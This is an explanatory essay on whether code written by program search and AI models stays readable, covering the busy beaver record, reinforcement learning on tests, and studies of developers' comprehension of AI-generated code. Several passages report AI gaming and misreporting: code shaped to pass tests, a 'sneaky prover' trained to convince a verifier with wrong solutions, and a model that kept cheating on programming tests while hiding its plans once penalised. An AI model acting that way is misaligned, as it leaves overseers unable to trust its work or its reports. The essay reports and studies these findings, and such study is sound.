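In the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962, the goal is to find a very small program that runs for as many steps as possible before it stops. Programs that run forever don't count. Each program is a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The tape starts blank. With five states and two symbols, a complete program has ten instructions.

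Marxen and Buntrock (1990), in *Attacking the Busy Beaver 5*, described a computer search for such machines. In September 1989 they had found one that ran for 47,176,870 steps. The record list *Busy Beaver* gives its ten instructions in a compact code. Written out, they are:

| State | If the square is blank | If the square holds a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | write a 1, move left, go to state 2 | keep the 1, move right, go to state 3 |
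| 2 | write a 1, move left, go to state 3 | keep the 1, move left, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | write a 1, move left, go to state 4 | erase the 1, move right, go to state 5 |
| 4 | write a 1, move right, go to state 1 | keep the 1, move right, stay in state 4 |
| 5 | write a 1, move left, stop | erase the 1, move right, go to state 1 |

Anyone can carry out the machine's first steps on paper. It starts in state 1, writes four 1s while moving left, turns round, and soon begins erasing some of them. Nothing in the ten instructions suggests that it will run for 47 million steps, or that it will ever stop.

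Later analysis did find a shorter explanation. According to bbchallenge's *5-state busy beaver winner*, the machine in effect applies a simple rule of arithmetic over and over to a number stored on the tape. The number x starts at 0, and the rule depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3:

- if the remainder is 0, replace x with (5x + 18)/3
- if the remainder is 1, replace x with (5x + 22)/3
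- if the remainder is 2, stop

x goes from 0 to 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. The machine uses the rule 15 times, including the time it stops. If the remainders behaved like random draws, a run this long would happen about once in 300 tries. We can explain what the machine is doing, but the best known reason why it lasts so long may be that a search through millions of machines picked it for that.

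### Why the record took until 2024 to prove

To prove that this machine is the winner, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either stops sooner or never stops. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains that a computer has to consider only 181,385,789 of them if it generates them without needless duplicates.

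The machines that halt are easy, because a modern computer can run each of them to the end. A machine still running after 47,176,870 steps is harder, because it might stop on the next step or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no single method can settle this for every program. People have to find a reason why each machine, or each family of machines, will never stop. For example, some machines in state 1 on a blank square always write a 1, move right and stay in state 1. If such a machine is in state 1 on a blank square and every square to its right is blank, it will run forever. More generally, a machine will never stop if some description fits it at the start, still fits after every step, and never fits a machine that is about to stop.

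It was also unclear in advance whether people could find such reasons for all the five-state machines. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742. Somebody has built a 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample and stops only if it finds one. The machine is tiny and its purpose is clear, but nobody knows whether it ever stops. If a five-state machine had contained a problem like this, the proof might have had to wait for a breakthrough in mathematics. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value.

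Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a program in 2003 that he said could settle all but 43 of the machines. For some years, other people had trouble confirming this because his program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal.

The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that began in 2022, solved the problem. It eventually involved hundreds of people, most of them without academic jobs. Its members wrote programs called deciders, each of which could settle a large family of machines. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed their own proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, eventually falls into a repeating pattern, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so no computer could have discovered this by running it one step at a time. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. The team announced the complete result in July 2024,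 in bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*. They had checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies every step, and this also ensured that no machine had been overlooked.

People can now explain why each of the thirteen programs never stops, and the explanation for Skelet #1 is vastly shorter than a run of the machine. Finding the explanations took a great deal of work, even though each program has only ten instructions. People did it mostly for its own sake, since the fifth busy beaver value has no uses elsewhere in computer science, according to Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits*.

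### Programs without recognisable parts

A search that gets no human examples tends to produce programs whose individual steps are simple and whose overall purpose is known, because somebody had to define the score. Readers have trouble understanding the levels between the steps and the purpose. In a sign function written by a person, one part checks whether the number is positive and another checks whether it is negative. Massalin's four instructions can't be divided this way, and neither can Thompson's circuit or the record-breaking busy beaver. People who explained such programs usually had to invent the missing parts themselves, such as particles in a row of cells or a rule of arithmetic on a Turing machine's tape.

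All of these programs were very small, which was hard to avoid because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with length. With 20 instructions to choose from, there are 160,000 programs with four instructions, and Massalin's computer could have tested them all in about three seconds. Testing every program with 13 instructions would have taken it more than 50,000 years, so Massalin had to rule out most combinations in advance to get that far. Evolution can reach larger programs, but it has to test many candidates. Thompson needed five seconds to test each one, so evolving a circuit with 32 working cells took weeks.

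Size was not what made any of these programs hard to understand. They support the prediction that machines will write programs with no explanation shorter than the program itself, at least until someone works hard to find one, but they provide little evidence about large systems. A 10,000-line program with no recognisable parts would probably be far harder to explain than any of them, but these early searches could not have found one. DeepMind's AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve have since taken program search further. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes, so its search again draws on human code, which those models were trained on.

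## The case that AI code stays readable, and what training for results does to it

Some people expect AI code to stay readable because a language model, unlike a program search, learns by imitating code that people wrote, often for other people to work on. Suppose that programmers who type `def average_temperature(` continue with `readings` 30 per cent of the time, `temps` 20 per cent of the time and `q7` almost never. A model gets the best score in training when the probabilities it gives these continuations match those frequencies. When it later writes a program, it will usually pick a name like `readings`, split the work into functions roughly where a programmer would, and add the sort of comments programmers write above them.

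The model doesn't need to have a reader in mind to do this, and it picks up bad habits the same way. If a file is full of one-letter names, the model will probably add more. Developers later train models on answers that people preferred, which should help readability a little, because people comparing two programs tend to choose the one they can follow.

The languages have also stayed readable. People can still type almost every widely used language in Notepad, even though visual languages, in which programmers connect boxes on a screen, have existed for decades. APL, a language from the 1960s with its own special symbols, never got beyond a niche. Companies that sell AI coding tools work hard to fit them into existing languages and systems. So it is reasonable to expect code to stay readable as long as models work within those languages, and to expect serious trouble only if models replace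 those languages.

This argument applies better to individual lines than to whole systems. It also depends on imitation remaining the main influence on how models write, although developers increasingly train them for results as well.

### Developers who took over AI-assisted code

A good test of whether code is readable is to give it to someone who has to change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, did this with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. First, one group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and others without. New participants then each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI help.

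The researchers measured how long the second group took, how productive they felt, how much of the code their tests covered, and the code's CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that goes down for features known to make code harder to work with, such as deeply nested conditions. In the first phase, AI had cut the median completion time by 30.7 per cent. In the second group, the researchers found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between people who inherited AI-assisted code and people who inherited code written without AI.

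The experiment could have missed a modest difference. Many participants didn't finish in one sitting, and for most of them the researchers had to rely on the participants' own estimates of how long they had worked. The participants who used AI in the first phase also already liked using it, although the analysis accounted for their Java skill. The lead author works for CodeScene, the company behind the CodeHealth score, but the completion-time result doesn't depend on that score.

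A bigger limitation is that the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Developers using the assistant could rename a variable or reject a bad suggestion before the code was finished. The result is therefore reassuring about code that somebody wrote with AI help, but it provides little evidence about code that an agent wrote and nobody read.

### How readable newer models' code is

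Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared code written by people with code written by GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek v4 and Qwen 3.5. They collected 2,735 Python tasks that people had solved before 2022, 1,000 of them from public projects and the rest from LeetCode, a website of programming problems, and had each model write its own solutions. They rated the results with a scoring program they had trained on human judgements of 360 pieces of code.

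The models' code scored higher than the human code in 57 per cent of comparisons on the project tasks and 51 per cent on the LeetCode problems. GPT-5 did worse than people on LeetCode, where its code scored higher in only 42 per cent of comparisons. Overall, the difference between models and people was small.

Their faults were less alike. Two of the researchers read 1,000 pairs of solutions, using the highest-scoring model's answer for each task. When the human code was the less readable of the two, it often lacked comments it needed or had an inconsistent style. The models' weaker solutions tended to have unnecessarily complicated structures, calls to unfamiliar library functions and comments that added nothing, like this one:

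```python
# Add one to the counter
counter = counter + 1
```

These are roughly the faults to expect from a model that has learned what good code looks like but not when a comment is useful. They are mild compared with the obscurity of the four-instruction sign function that Massalin's search found.

The scoring program matched human judgements only about three-quarters of the time, and it measured features such as wording, layout and line length. The human functions were between 5 and 100 lines long, and nobody in the study had to change any code. So the study supports the claim that models write readable functions, but it doesn't cover whole systems.

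Automatic measures can also miss what matters to readers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) re-tested several techniques for improving generated code, including Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Compared with a single attempt, Self-Refine removed about one to four of an automatic checker's maintainability warnings per thousand lines. A rival technique left another four or five fewer, yet people apparently saw little difference, rating Self-Refine and every other technique within 0.19 points of it.

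### Claude's C compiler

A much larger example appeared in February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on a C compiler. He wrote tests and set up their working environment, but left the compiler itself to them. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000, they produced around 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, though it needed help from gcc for some steps.

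Carlini thought the quality of the code was reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer would write. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. The compiler also produced slower programs than gcc does with all its optimisations switched off.

Chris Lattner, who started the widely used LLVM compiler project, then reviewed the code. He compared it to a competent textbook implementation, like one a strong team of students might build early in a project. The compiler followed the usual design, in which one part reads the C code, others transform an intermediate form of it, and the last part produces instructions for a particular processor. An expert could therefore navigate 100,000 lines that no person had typed. But Lattner also thought several design choices were better suited to passing tests than to building general solutions.

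This is good evidence that imitation can carry over from single functions to the design of a whole program. But a compiler is a favourable case. Textbooks describe how to build one, the source code of several is public, and there are thousands of ready-made tests. Lattner had also spent years building compilers with a similar structure, so he could supply much of what Naur called the theory from his own experience. Someone who inherits a payroll system that AI wrote for one company will have no textbook that explains it.

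### What a reward for passing tests leaves out

Reinforcement learning on tests starts with a task, such as returning the highest number in a list. The model writes several programs for it, and a computer runs each of them on the tests. Suppose it writes these three:

```python
def hottest(readings):
    return max(readings)

def f(x):
    return sorted(x)[-1]

def highest(temps):
    return temps[0]
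```

The first two programs return the highest number. The third returns whichever number comes first, so it fails. If a program that passes gets 1 point and one that fails gets 0, the average score is 2/3. A common form of this training compares each program's score with that average. The first two are 1/3 above it and the third is 2/3 below it. The training then makes the model a little more likely to write the tokens in the first two programs and less likely to write those in the third.

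Training encourages the name `x` as much as `readings`, because each appeared in a program that passed the tests. It discourages the sensible name `temps` because that name appeared in a program that failed. Over many tasks these accidents should roughly cancel out. The tests don't push the model towards unreadable code, but they don't keep its code readable either.

Developers often add something that does. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

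reward = test score − β × distance from the original model

The distance measures how much the model's probabilities for each token have changed. With a large β, the model keeps most of its old habits, including those that make its code readable, but with a small β or very long training they can change a lot if that helps the model pass.

And style sometimes does help. Suppose somebody adds a test that gives the function an empty list and checks only that it doesn't crash. The plain version of `hottest` fails, because an empty list has no maximum. This version passes:

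```python
def hottest(readings):
    try:
        return max(readings)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The code is easy to read, but the rest of the program can no longer distinguish a list without readings from a temperature of 0 degrees. It may also hide other mistakes, such as a list that contains text. A model rewarded for such code on thousands of tasks will probably learn to write it everywhere, and readers will have to work out which precautions matter.

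Training for results may also help keep code readable. A model predicts each token from the text before it, including the code it has just written. If it has named a variable `readings_in_celsius`, it is less likely to leave out the conversion to Fahrenheit thirty lines later. Training for results would then favour the clear name. Developers can also reward clarity directly by having a second model judge the code, which is much cheaper than asking people, but the judge may reward code that only looks clear. It would take experiments to find out which of these effects is strongest.

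### OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested something close to this on written solutions to school mathematics problems. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for reaching the right answer. The model became very good at this, but its solutions grew longer and solved the same problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

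The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors could do this reliably for the original model's solutions, but they were noticeably slower and less accurate with the trained model's. This happened mostly on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where people most need to check its work.

To keep the solutions legible, the researchers set up a game with a "prover" that writes solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that judges them. They instructed the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Each round had two stages:

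- The verifier learned to recognise correct solutions, using a mixture of right and wrong ones from earlier rounds.
- The prover then practised against that verifier. In its helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In its sneaky role, it earned them for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.

The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from relying on appearances. If the verifier accepts any solution with neatly numbered steps, the sneaky prover will learn to number its steps, and the next round will include many wrong solutions with numbered steps.

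In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Over several rounds, people became better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training used only the small verifier's judgements. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often, but they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax".

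The results depended on the size of the verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak, illegible solutions. A verifier as big as the prover produced accurate solutions that people found hard to follow. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

The experiment used one set of fairly easy problems with known answers and gave people only 45 seconds to judge each solution. The paper includes an example of sorting code that sacrifices clarity for speed, but only to illustrate the worry. Code may also be less likely to become unreadable in this way, because it has to run, and a program that solves its problem three times over will be slow. The accuracy lost by training for legibility might be avoidable. The researchers suggested letting one model solve a problem without regard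 to readability and training another to write up the solution for people.

Later models showed similar signs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning without first using worked examples. In January 2025, it reported that the model reasoned well, but that its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. Rewarding how reasoning looks can cause another problem. When OpenAI penalised a model for openly planning to cheat on programming tests, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

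These cases all concern the text that models write while working out an answer. Developers have less reason to care about the style of that text than about the style of the code they deliver to customers, so it probably deteriorates sooner. The cases support the claim that training for results can reduce readability if nothing else in the training protects it, but they don't show how far that has happened in code.

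### Search with and without a language model

DeepMind's AlphaDev, published in 2023, was trained for results without any human code to imitate. It built short assembly programs one instruction at a time and was rewarded for making them correct and fast. Its program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version.

The saving comes at a point where the human version calculates the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. AlphaDev's version calculates only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same result because an earlier step has already ensured that B is no bigger than C. As with the superoptimizer's results, people could explain the program once they had studied it. DeepMind's engineers also translated the new routines from assembly into C++ that other programmers can read, and the routines became part of a standard library used all over the world.

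FunSearch, which DeepMind published later the same year, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. One problem DeepMind applied it to resembles the card game Set, in which players look for groups of three cards that match in a particular way. A player can lay out at most 20 of the game's 81 cards without including such a group. Mathematicians study larger versions, where each card has more than four features. People wrote most of the program for building collections without a matching group, and the language model repeatedly rewrote one function that determines which card to try next. For cards with eight features, this produced a collection of 512 cards, compared with the previous record of 496.

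The results were short Python functions. When the researchers read one for a related problem, they noticed a symmetry they hadn't known about. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and got an even better result. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, had taken years of study to explain even partially.

AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs. Google used it to find a rule for assigning jobs to computers in its data centres. If c is the share of a computer's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, the rule gives that computer the score

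−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers higher scores. A job that would take half of both gets −3. A job that would take 80 per cent of the processor capacity and 10 per cent of the memory gets about −9, because it would leave a lot of memory that no other job could use. Google said the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of its computing resources worldwide. It preferred this to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

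The code is easy to read, and anyone can see roughly why the formula works. But the best reason for giving all four parts equal weight may be that this version did well in simulations, and that part of the program has no shorter explanation.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve suggest that people can search extensively for programs that get results and still end up with readable ones, but they don't settle what reinforcement learning does to a model. FunSearch kept the best programs without retraining the language model on them, so the model continued to make suggestions in the style it had learned from people, even when a successful program was strange. FunSearch also favoured shorter programs when choosing which ones to build on.

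### What happens to whole projects

The closest thing to evidence about whole systems comes from projects that started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 public projects whose files included settings for Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had none, and compared how the two groups changed over time. For example, if a project's complexity rose from 1,000 to 1,560 but, judging by similar projects, would have reached 1,100 anyway, the study attributes only the difference between 1,100 and 1,560 to Cursor, an increase of about 42 per cent.

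That is also the average increase in complexity that they found. Their measure, cognitive complexity, is meant to show how hard code is to understand. It counts things like branches and loops, with more points for nested ones. Their estimates allow for the number of lines in each project, so the increase isn't simply the result of having more code. Warnings from an automatic checker rose by 30 per cent. The number of lines developers added was three to five times higher in the first month, but this gain had disappeared after two months. He and colleagues also found signs that the extra warnings and complexity slowed later work.

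The study has some gaps. A settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much of the code it wrote, and developers in either group may have used other AI tools. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so many of them began with older models. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to read the code. The results still fit the worry that teams end up with systems they don't understand as a whole, but they don't show that training for results was the cause. Another explanation may be that developers who can suddenly add several times as much code spend less time tidying it up.

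In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at the code. They deleted the contents of certain functions in real projects and had agents rewrite them. The new functions had to pass the same tests as the originals. An agent then had to make a further change to either the human version or the agent's version. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5.

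The agents usually did worse when they built on agent code than on human code. GLM had the biggest drop, with its success rate falling from 45.2 to 32.0 per cent on a set of larger tasks from professional projects. Several comparisons showed no drop, and in one of them, which had only 16 tasks, Claude did better on agent code. Across all models, the agents succeeded with only one of the two versions in 454 cases, and in 64 per cent of those it was the human version.

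Standard measures of complexity mostly didn't explain the difference. The clearest signs were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which the `hottest` example suggests training on tests could damage. But Patel and colleagues didn't compare models before and after such training, so that explanation is a guess. The comparison may also favour human code, because the projects are public and the agents may have seen the original functions, or even the required changes, in training. Human maintainers might cope better or worse than the agents did. The researchers didn't test this because they would have had to recruit many developers.

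### Languages designed for models

Models could also stop using languages that people can read. Cass raised the idea of having them write intermediate code directly. According to Slashdot, he admitted that this would turn programs into "inscrutable black boxes", but he thought people could still divide them into modules and test each one. He didn't want models to write machine code, because different processors need different instructions.

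The programmer Mark Seemann makes a broader case against machine code in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026), starting with the same problem of portability. A company that sells a program for both Windows PCs and phones would have to ask the model for two sets of machine code. Models don't give the same answer every time, so these could be two different programs, each with its own bugs. A program in a language like C avoids this because a compiler can translate the same text for both kinds of device.

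Seemann's other objections would apply even if nobody ever read the code. Other programs can check code written in a high-level language. Many of these languages have a type system, a set of rules about which kinds of data can go where, and a program that breaks the rules won't compile. Some also rule out common security holes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which is easy to do by accident in C. Seemann doubts that testing alone could convince anyone that a black box was secure, and he wouldn't trust a model to write a secure program in C either.

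He would rather see a new language for models with as many automatic checks as possible, even if people found it inconvenient to write. The temperature function shows what this could achieve. In Haskell, a language with a strict type system, a programmer can declare it like this:

```haskell
hottest :: [Double] -> Maybe Double
```

The function takes a list of numbers and returns either a number or nothing. Code that calls it must handle the possibility of nothing before using the result as an ordinary number. With the right settings, the compiler will reject code that handles only one of the two cases. A model could still write a function that returns 0 for an empty list, but that would no longer be the easiest way to avoid a crash. A human reader can also see from the declaration that there may be no result, which the Python version doesn't show.

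It isn't clear how quickly such languages could catch on. Models do much better in languages they have seen in training, and a new language has no existing code to learn from. Ronacher (2026) writes in *A Language For Agents* that he used to think this would keep existing languages in place but now expects more new ones. Willison (2025) suggested that most languages are so similar that a few thousand tokens of explanation and examples would teach a model a new one, especially if it could run the compiler and correct its mistakes. Willison (2026) described nanolang, a small language that Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, created for models. It requires programs to include tests. But Andrea Griffiths of GitHub, also cited by Slashdot, had not seen any language of this kind gain meaningful adoption.

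## How well people understand code a machine wrote for them

A programmer can ask a language model for a function, run the tests and keep the result without understanding how the function works. Programmers have always inherited code from other people, but until recently they could usually explain code they had just finished. Several research teams have measured how much of that understanding people lose when a model writes the code.

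People could find AI-written code harder to understand because it is hard to read, or because they didn't write it. Better training could make models write more readable code. The second problem arises with any code that someone else wrote, even a tidy colleague, so a clearer style would only partly help.

### Looking for faults in three programs

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 people who knew at least some Java, including students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person was given three small tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice from the customer type and order size. They wrote one program themselves, produced another with a chat model's help, and only read the description of the third task. Both programs had to pass the researchers' tests.

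The experimenter then planted faults by hand in those two programs and in a ready-made solution to the task participants had only read about. In the temperature function `report`, such faults might include starting the loop at item 2 or subtracting 32 instead of adding it. Participants got the task description and the broken code, and had to mark the faults without AI or any other help. Until then, they had thought the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no reason to memorise anything.

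Researchers call this a crossover design. Every participant works under every condition, and different participants get different tasks under each one:

| Participant | Line break | Grades | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | writes it | uses the model | only reads the description |
| B | only reads the description | writes it | uses the model |
| C | uses the model | only reads the description | writes it |

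This lets the researchers compare each person with themselves. If one group had written code and another had used the model, a few unusually good programmers in either group could have produced a difference. The researchers also rotated the tasks so that an easy one wouldn't favour one condition, and varied the order because people may get better at finding faults as they go.

The results were:

| | Self-written | With the model | Unseen |
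|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked lines that had no fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Estimated seconds per fault | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The last row comes from a statistical model that allows for the task, the order and each person's experience. People took about 28 per cent longer per fault in code they had produced with AI than in code they had written themselves. In unseen code, they took an estimated 2.7 times as long as in their own, or 168 per cent longer. Oertel and colleagues mistakenly write "268% longer" and name the self-written code as the slower one.

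The evidence is stronger for the gap between unseen code and code produced with the model (p < .001) than for the gap between self-written code and code produced with the model (p = .043). If there were no real difference, a gap at least as big as the first would turn up in fewer than 1 experiment in 1,000, and one at least as big as the second in about 4 in 100. The estimate of the second gap is also imprecise. Having written the code yourself could plausibly save anywhere from 1 to 38 per cent of the time per fault.

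Participants took 14 and a half minutes on average to produce a program with the model, compared with almost 25 minutes without it, and then spent only half a minute longer looking for faults. But they found fewer of the faults in the programs they had produced with the model, 112 of 140, compared with 124 of 140 in the programs they had written themselves.

Memory explains some of the gap. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59 per cent of the faults they found in their own programs and 34 per cent of those they found in the model-assisted ones. They looked for the faults in the same session as they wrote the programs. After a few months, they would remember much less of either program, so the advantage of having written one themselves would probably shrink, though they might still know why they had written it that way.

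The programs were also very small. Each task needed only one method (a function in Java). Some participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs, but the experiment didn't test larger programs or coding agents.

The model was weak by current standards. To protect participants' data, the researchers ran a compressed version of Qwen3-32B on their own computer, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Given only the description of the grades task, it failed on the first attempt ten times out of ten. The researchers used stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, for their own programming on the study. Someone who has to repair a model's mistakes gets to know its code, so people might learn less about code that a stronger model gets right the first time. But as Oertel and colleagues point out, a stronger model might write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier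 to understand.

### Difficult text or missing authorship

The unseen programs help separate the two causes, because a model had written two of the three. The third, the line-break program, was human code from a public library. People looking for faults were therefore mostly reading generated code, whether the program was unseen or one they had produced with the model. They still took about twice as long per fault in the unseen programs, and the code's origin can't explain most of that gap. People seem to have learned a good deal about the code by asking for it, judging it and testing it, although they hadn't typed most of it.

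Some of the gap may come from familiarity with the problem rather than with the program. People who had produced a grade calculator with the model had spent about 15 minutes thinking about grades, while those given the unseen version had only read the description. The comparison is also inexact because the unseen programs contained five faults and the others four.

The smaller gap, between self-written and model-assisted code, could come from the code itself or from not having written it. In interviews, eight participants, mostly less experienced ones, blamed the code, saying the model had used functions or shorthand they didn't know or had solved the problem in a way they wouldn't have. Five others thought they had done well partly because they had made mistakes while programming and so knew where things could go wrong. Programmers lose this benefit of writing code themselves when a model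 makes and corrects the mistakes.

People's impressions of code aren't reliable evidence. One participant said that human code was usually easier to understand and gave as an example a program they hadn't seen before, but a model had written that one too. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) reported that developers might not recognise a model's code unless told. Some praised its variable names as better than those many programmers choose. They also complained about repetitive loops and mistakes that a person wouldn't make, so code that looks familiar can still fail where a reader wouldn't expect it to.

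Beginners can struggle to read generated code, though not necessarily because a machine wrote it. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), 13 of 32 students mentioned library functions in generated code that they didn't understand. One had never seen the Python expression `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. Experienced Python programmers often write this too, so code written by a person could have confused the same student.

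A direct test would compare how quickly people find faults in human-written and generated code that is new to them. For the grades task, researchers could take one program by a developer and one by a model, check that both pass the same tests, and then plant matching faults in them. If readers needed 87 seconds per fault in both programs, the text would make no difference, and any disadvantage for people who use a model would have to come from not writing the code. If they needed 60 seconds in the human program and 87 in the model's, the model's text would be part of the problem. Oertel and colleagues' data don't allow this comparison, because the only human-written program their readers hadn't seen before was for a different task from the two generated ones.

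*Echoes of AI* came close to this comparison. Developers new to the code were about as fast with AI-assisted code as with code written without AI, which suggests that it wasn't much harder to read. But they may have misunderstood things that didn't affect how long they took to add a feature. Repeating the comparison with unedited code from a current agent would be more informative. The result could change with each new generation of models, but people still won't have the knowledge that comes from writing the code themselves.

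### What agent users know about their own code

Agents do more of the work than chat models because they edit the files themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a browser game, a version of noughts and crosses on a 25-square board. Some used an agent. The others used a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the examples. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

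The students then answered 12 questions about their own programs, which they hadn't expected. Since every program was different, another model filled in the details of the questions, and the researchers checked samples for errors. The average scores were:

| Question | Agent | Chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | .035 |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces is yours? | 59% | 96% | < .001 |
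| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% | .004 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | .92 |

On the question with two equivalent pieces of code, a student who guessed would be right half the time, so the agent users barely recognised their own programs. But this question mostly tests memory, since someone could understand both pieces perfectly and not remember which one the agent had used. The question about purpose is better evidence of a lack of understanding, because the students had the code in front of them and still often chose the wrong answer.

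Both causes may have contributed here. The agent users' JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users, probably in part because the agent users' games met more of the requirements. In one pair of sample questions, students had to say what the function `renderBoard` was for. The chatbot user's version copied the state of the board to the screen. The agent user's version also updated a line of text about whose turn it was and wrote a message to the browser's log. The right answer was the same for both, but the agent user had more code to read and more details that could mislead them.

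Among the agent users, those with shorter files and fewer comments scored higher. Balepur and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they had only 27 agent users. They also checked whether the chatbot users scored higher only because their less complete games led to easier questions. The gap remained after they accounted for how well each game worked.

### Tasks where understanding hardly differed

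The agent users did as well as the others on the questions about changes. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. They had tried out the game as they built it, and could have learned what it did that way. The paper also suggests that the questions may have been too easy, but that seems less likely because both groups got a quarter of them wrong.

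The students also had 20 minutes to extend their games with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had only the chatbot. The agent users did about as well as the others. They met an estimated 4 percentage points more of the requirements, but the data are compatible with anything from 16 points fewer to 24 points more.

Balepur and colleagues think that two effects cancelled out. By their estimate, agent users' scores rose by about 18 points because they started with better programs, and fell by about 20 because they understood those programs less well. This is plausible, but the researchers could assign students a tool but not a level of understanding, so students who did well on the questions may have been better at extending programs for some other reason. The estimate does adjust for their scores on an earlier quiz about web programming.

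The agent users seem to have understood their games nearly well enough for this task, although finding a rare fault in a game would probably take more understanding.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, also found no clear difference in understanding. They had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without the assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the work in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. They scored 52 per cent on questions about the application without Copilot and 48 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .59).

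With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of understanding. Everyone also used Copilot second, when knowing the application better should have raised their scores but tiredness may have lowered them. The questions were mostly about the existing application, not what the students or Copilot had just added, so the result is weak evidence about whether people understand generated code. It suggests that the students finished much more of the work without learning more about the program they were changing.

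A study of 21 participants by Alakmeh and others also found no major differences in comprehension between working with and without AI, according to Oertel and colleagues' summary. But one group of developers, whom Alakmeh's team described as steered by the AI, did well only while they had it and struggled with comprehension and with applying what they had learned to other tasks. An average over all participants can hide such a group if others use the same tool and still learn the code.

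### Learning an unfamiliar library

People also need general knowledge to read a program, such as how the libraries it uses work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help makes people less likely to learn this. They recruited 52 developers, most with at least seven years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several functions at the same time. In one of two tasks, the developers had to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. All of them could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution.

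The developers then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = .010). Shen and Tamkin call this 17 per cent, although 4.15 points are 15 per cent of the total. Anthropic, where Tamkin works and where Shen was a research fellow, gives the averages as 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without it. Those with the assistant hadn't finished the coding tasks significantly faster, and some had spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

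The biggest gap was in questions about finding errors and the smallest was in questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that both groups had read a similar amount of code, but those without the assistant had run into more errors, typically three compared with one. In Trio, a function can pause for a second with

```python
await trio.sleep(1)
```

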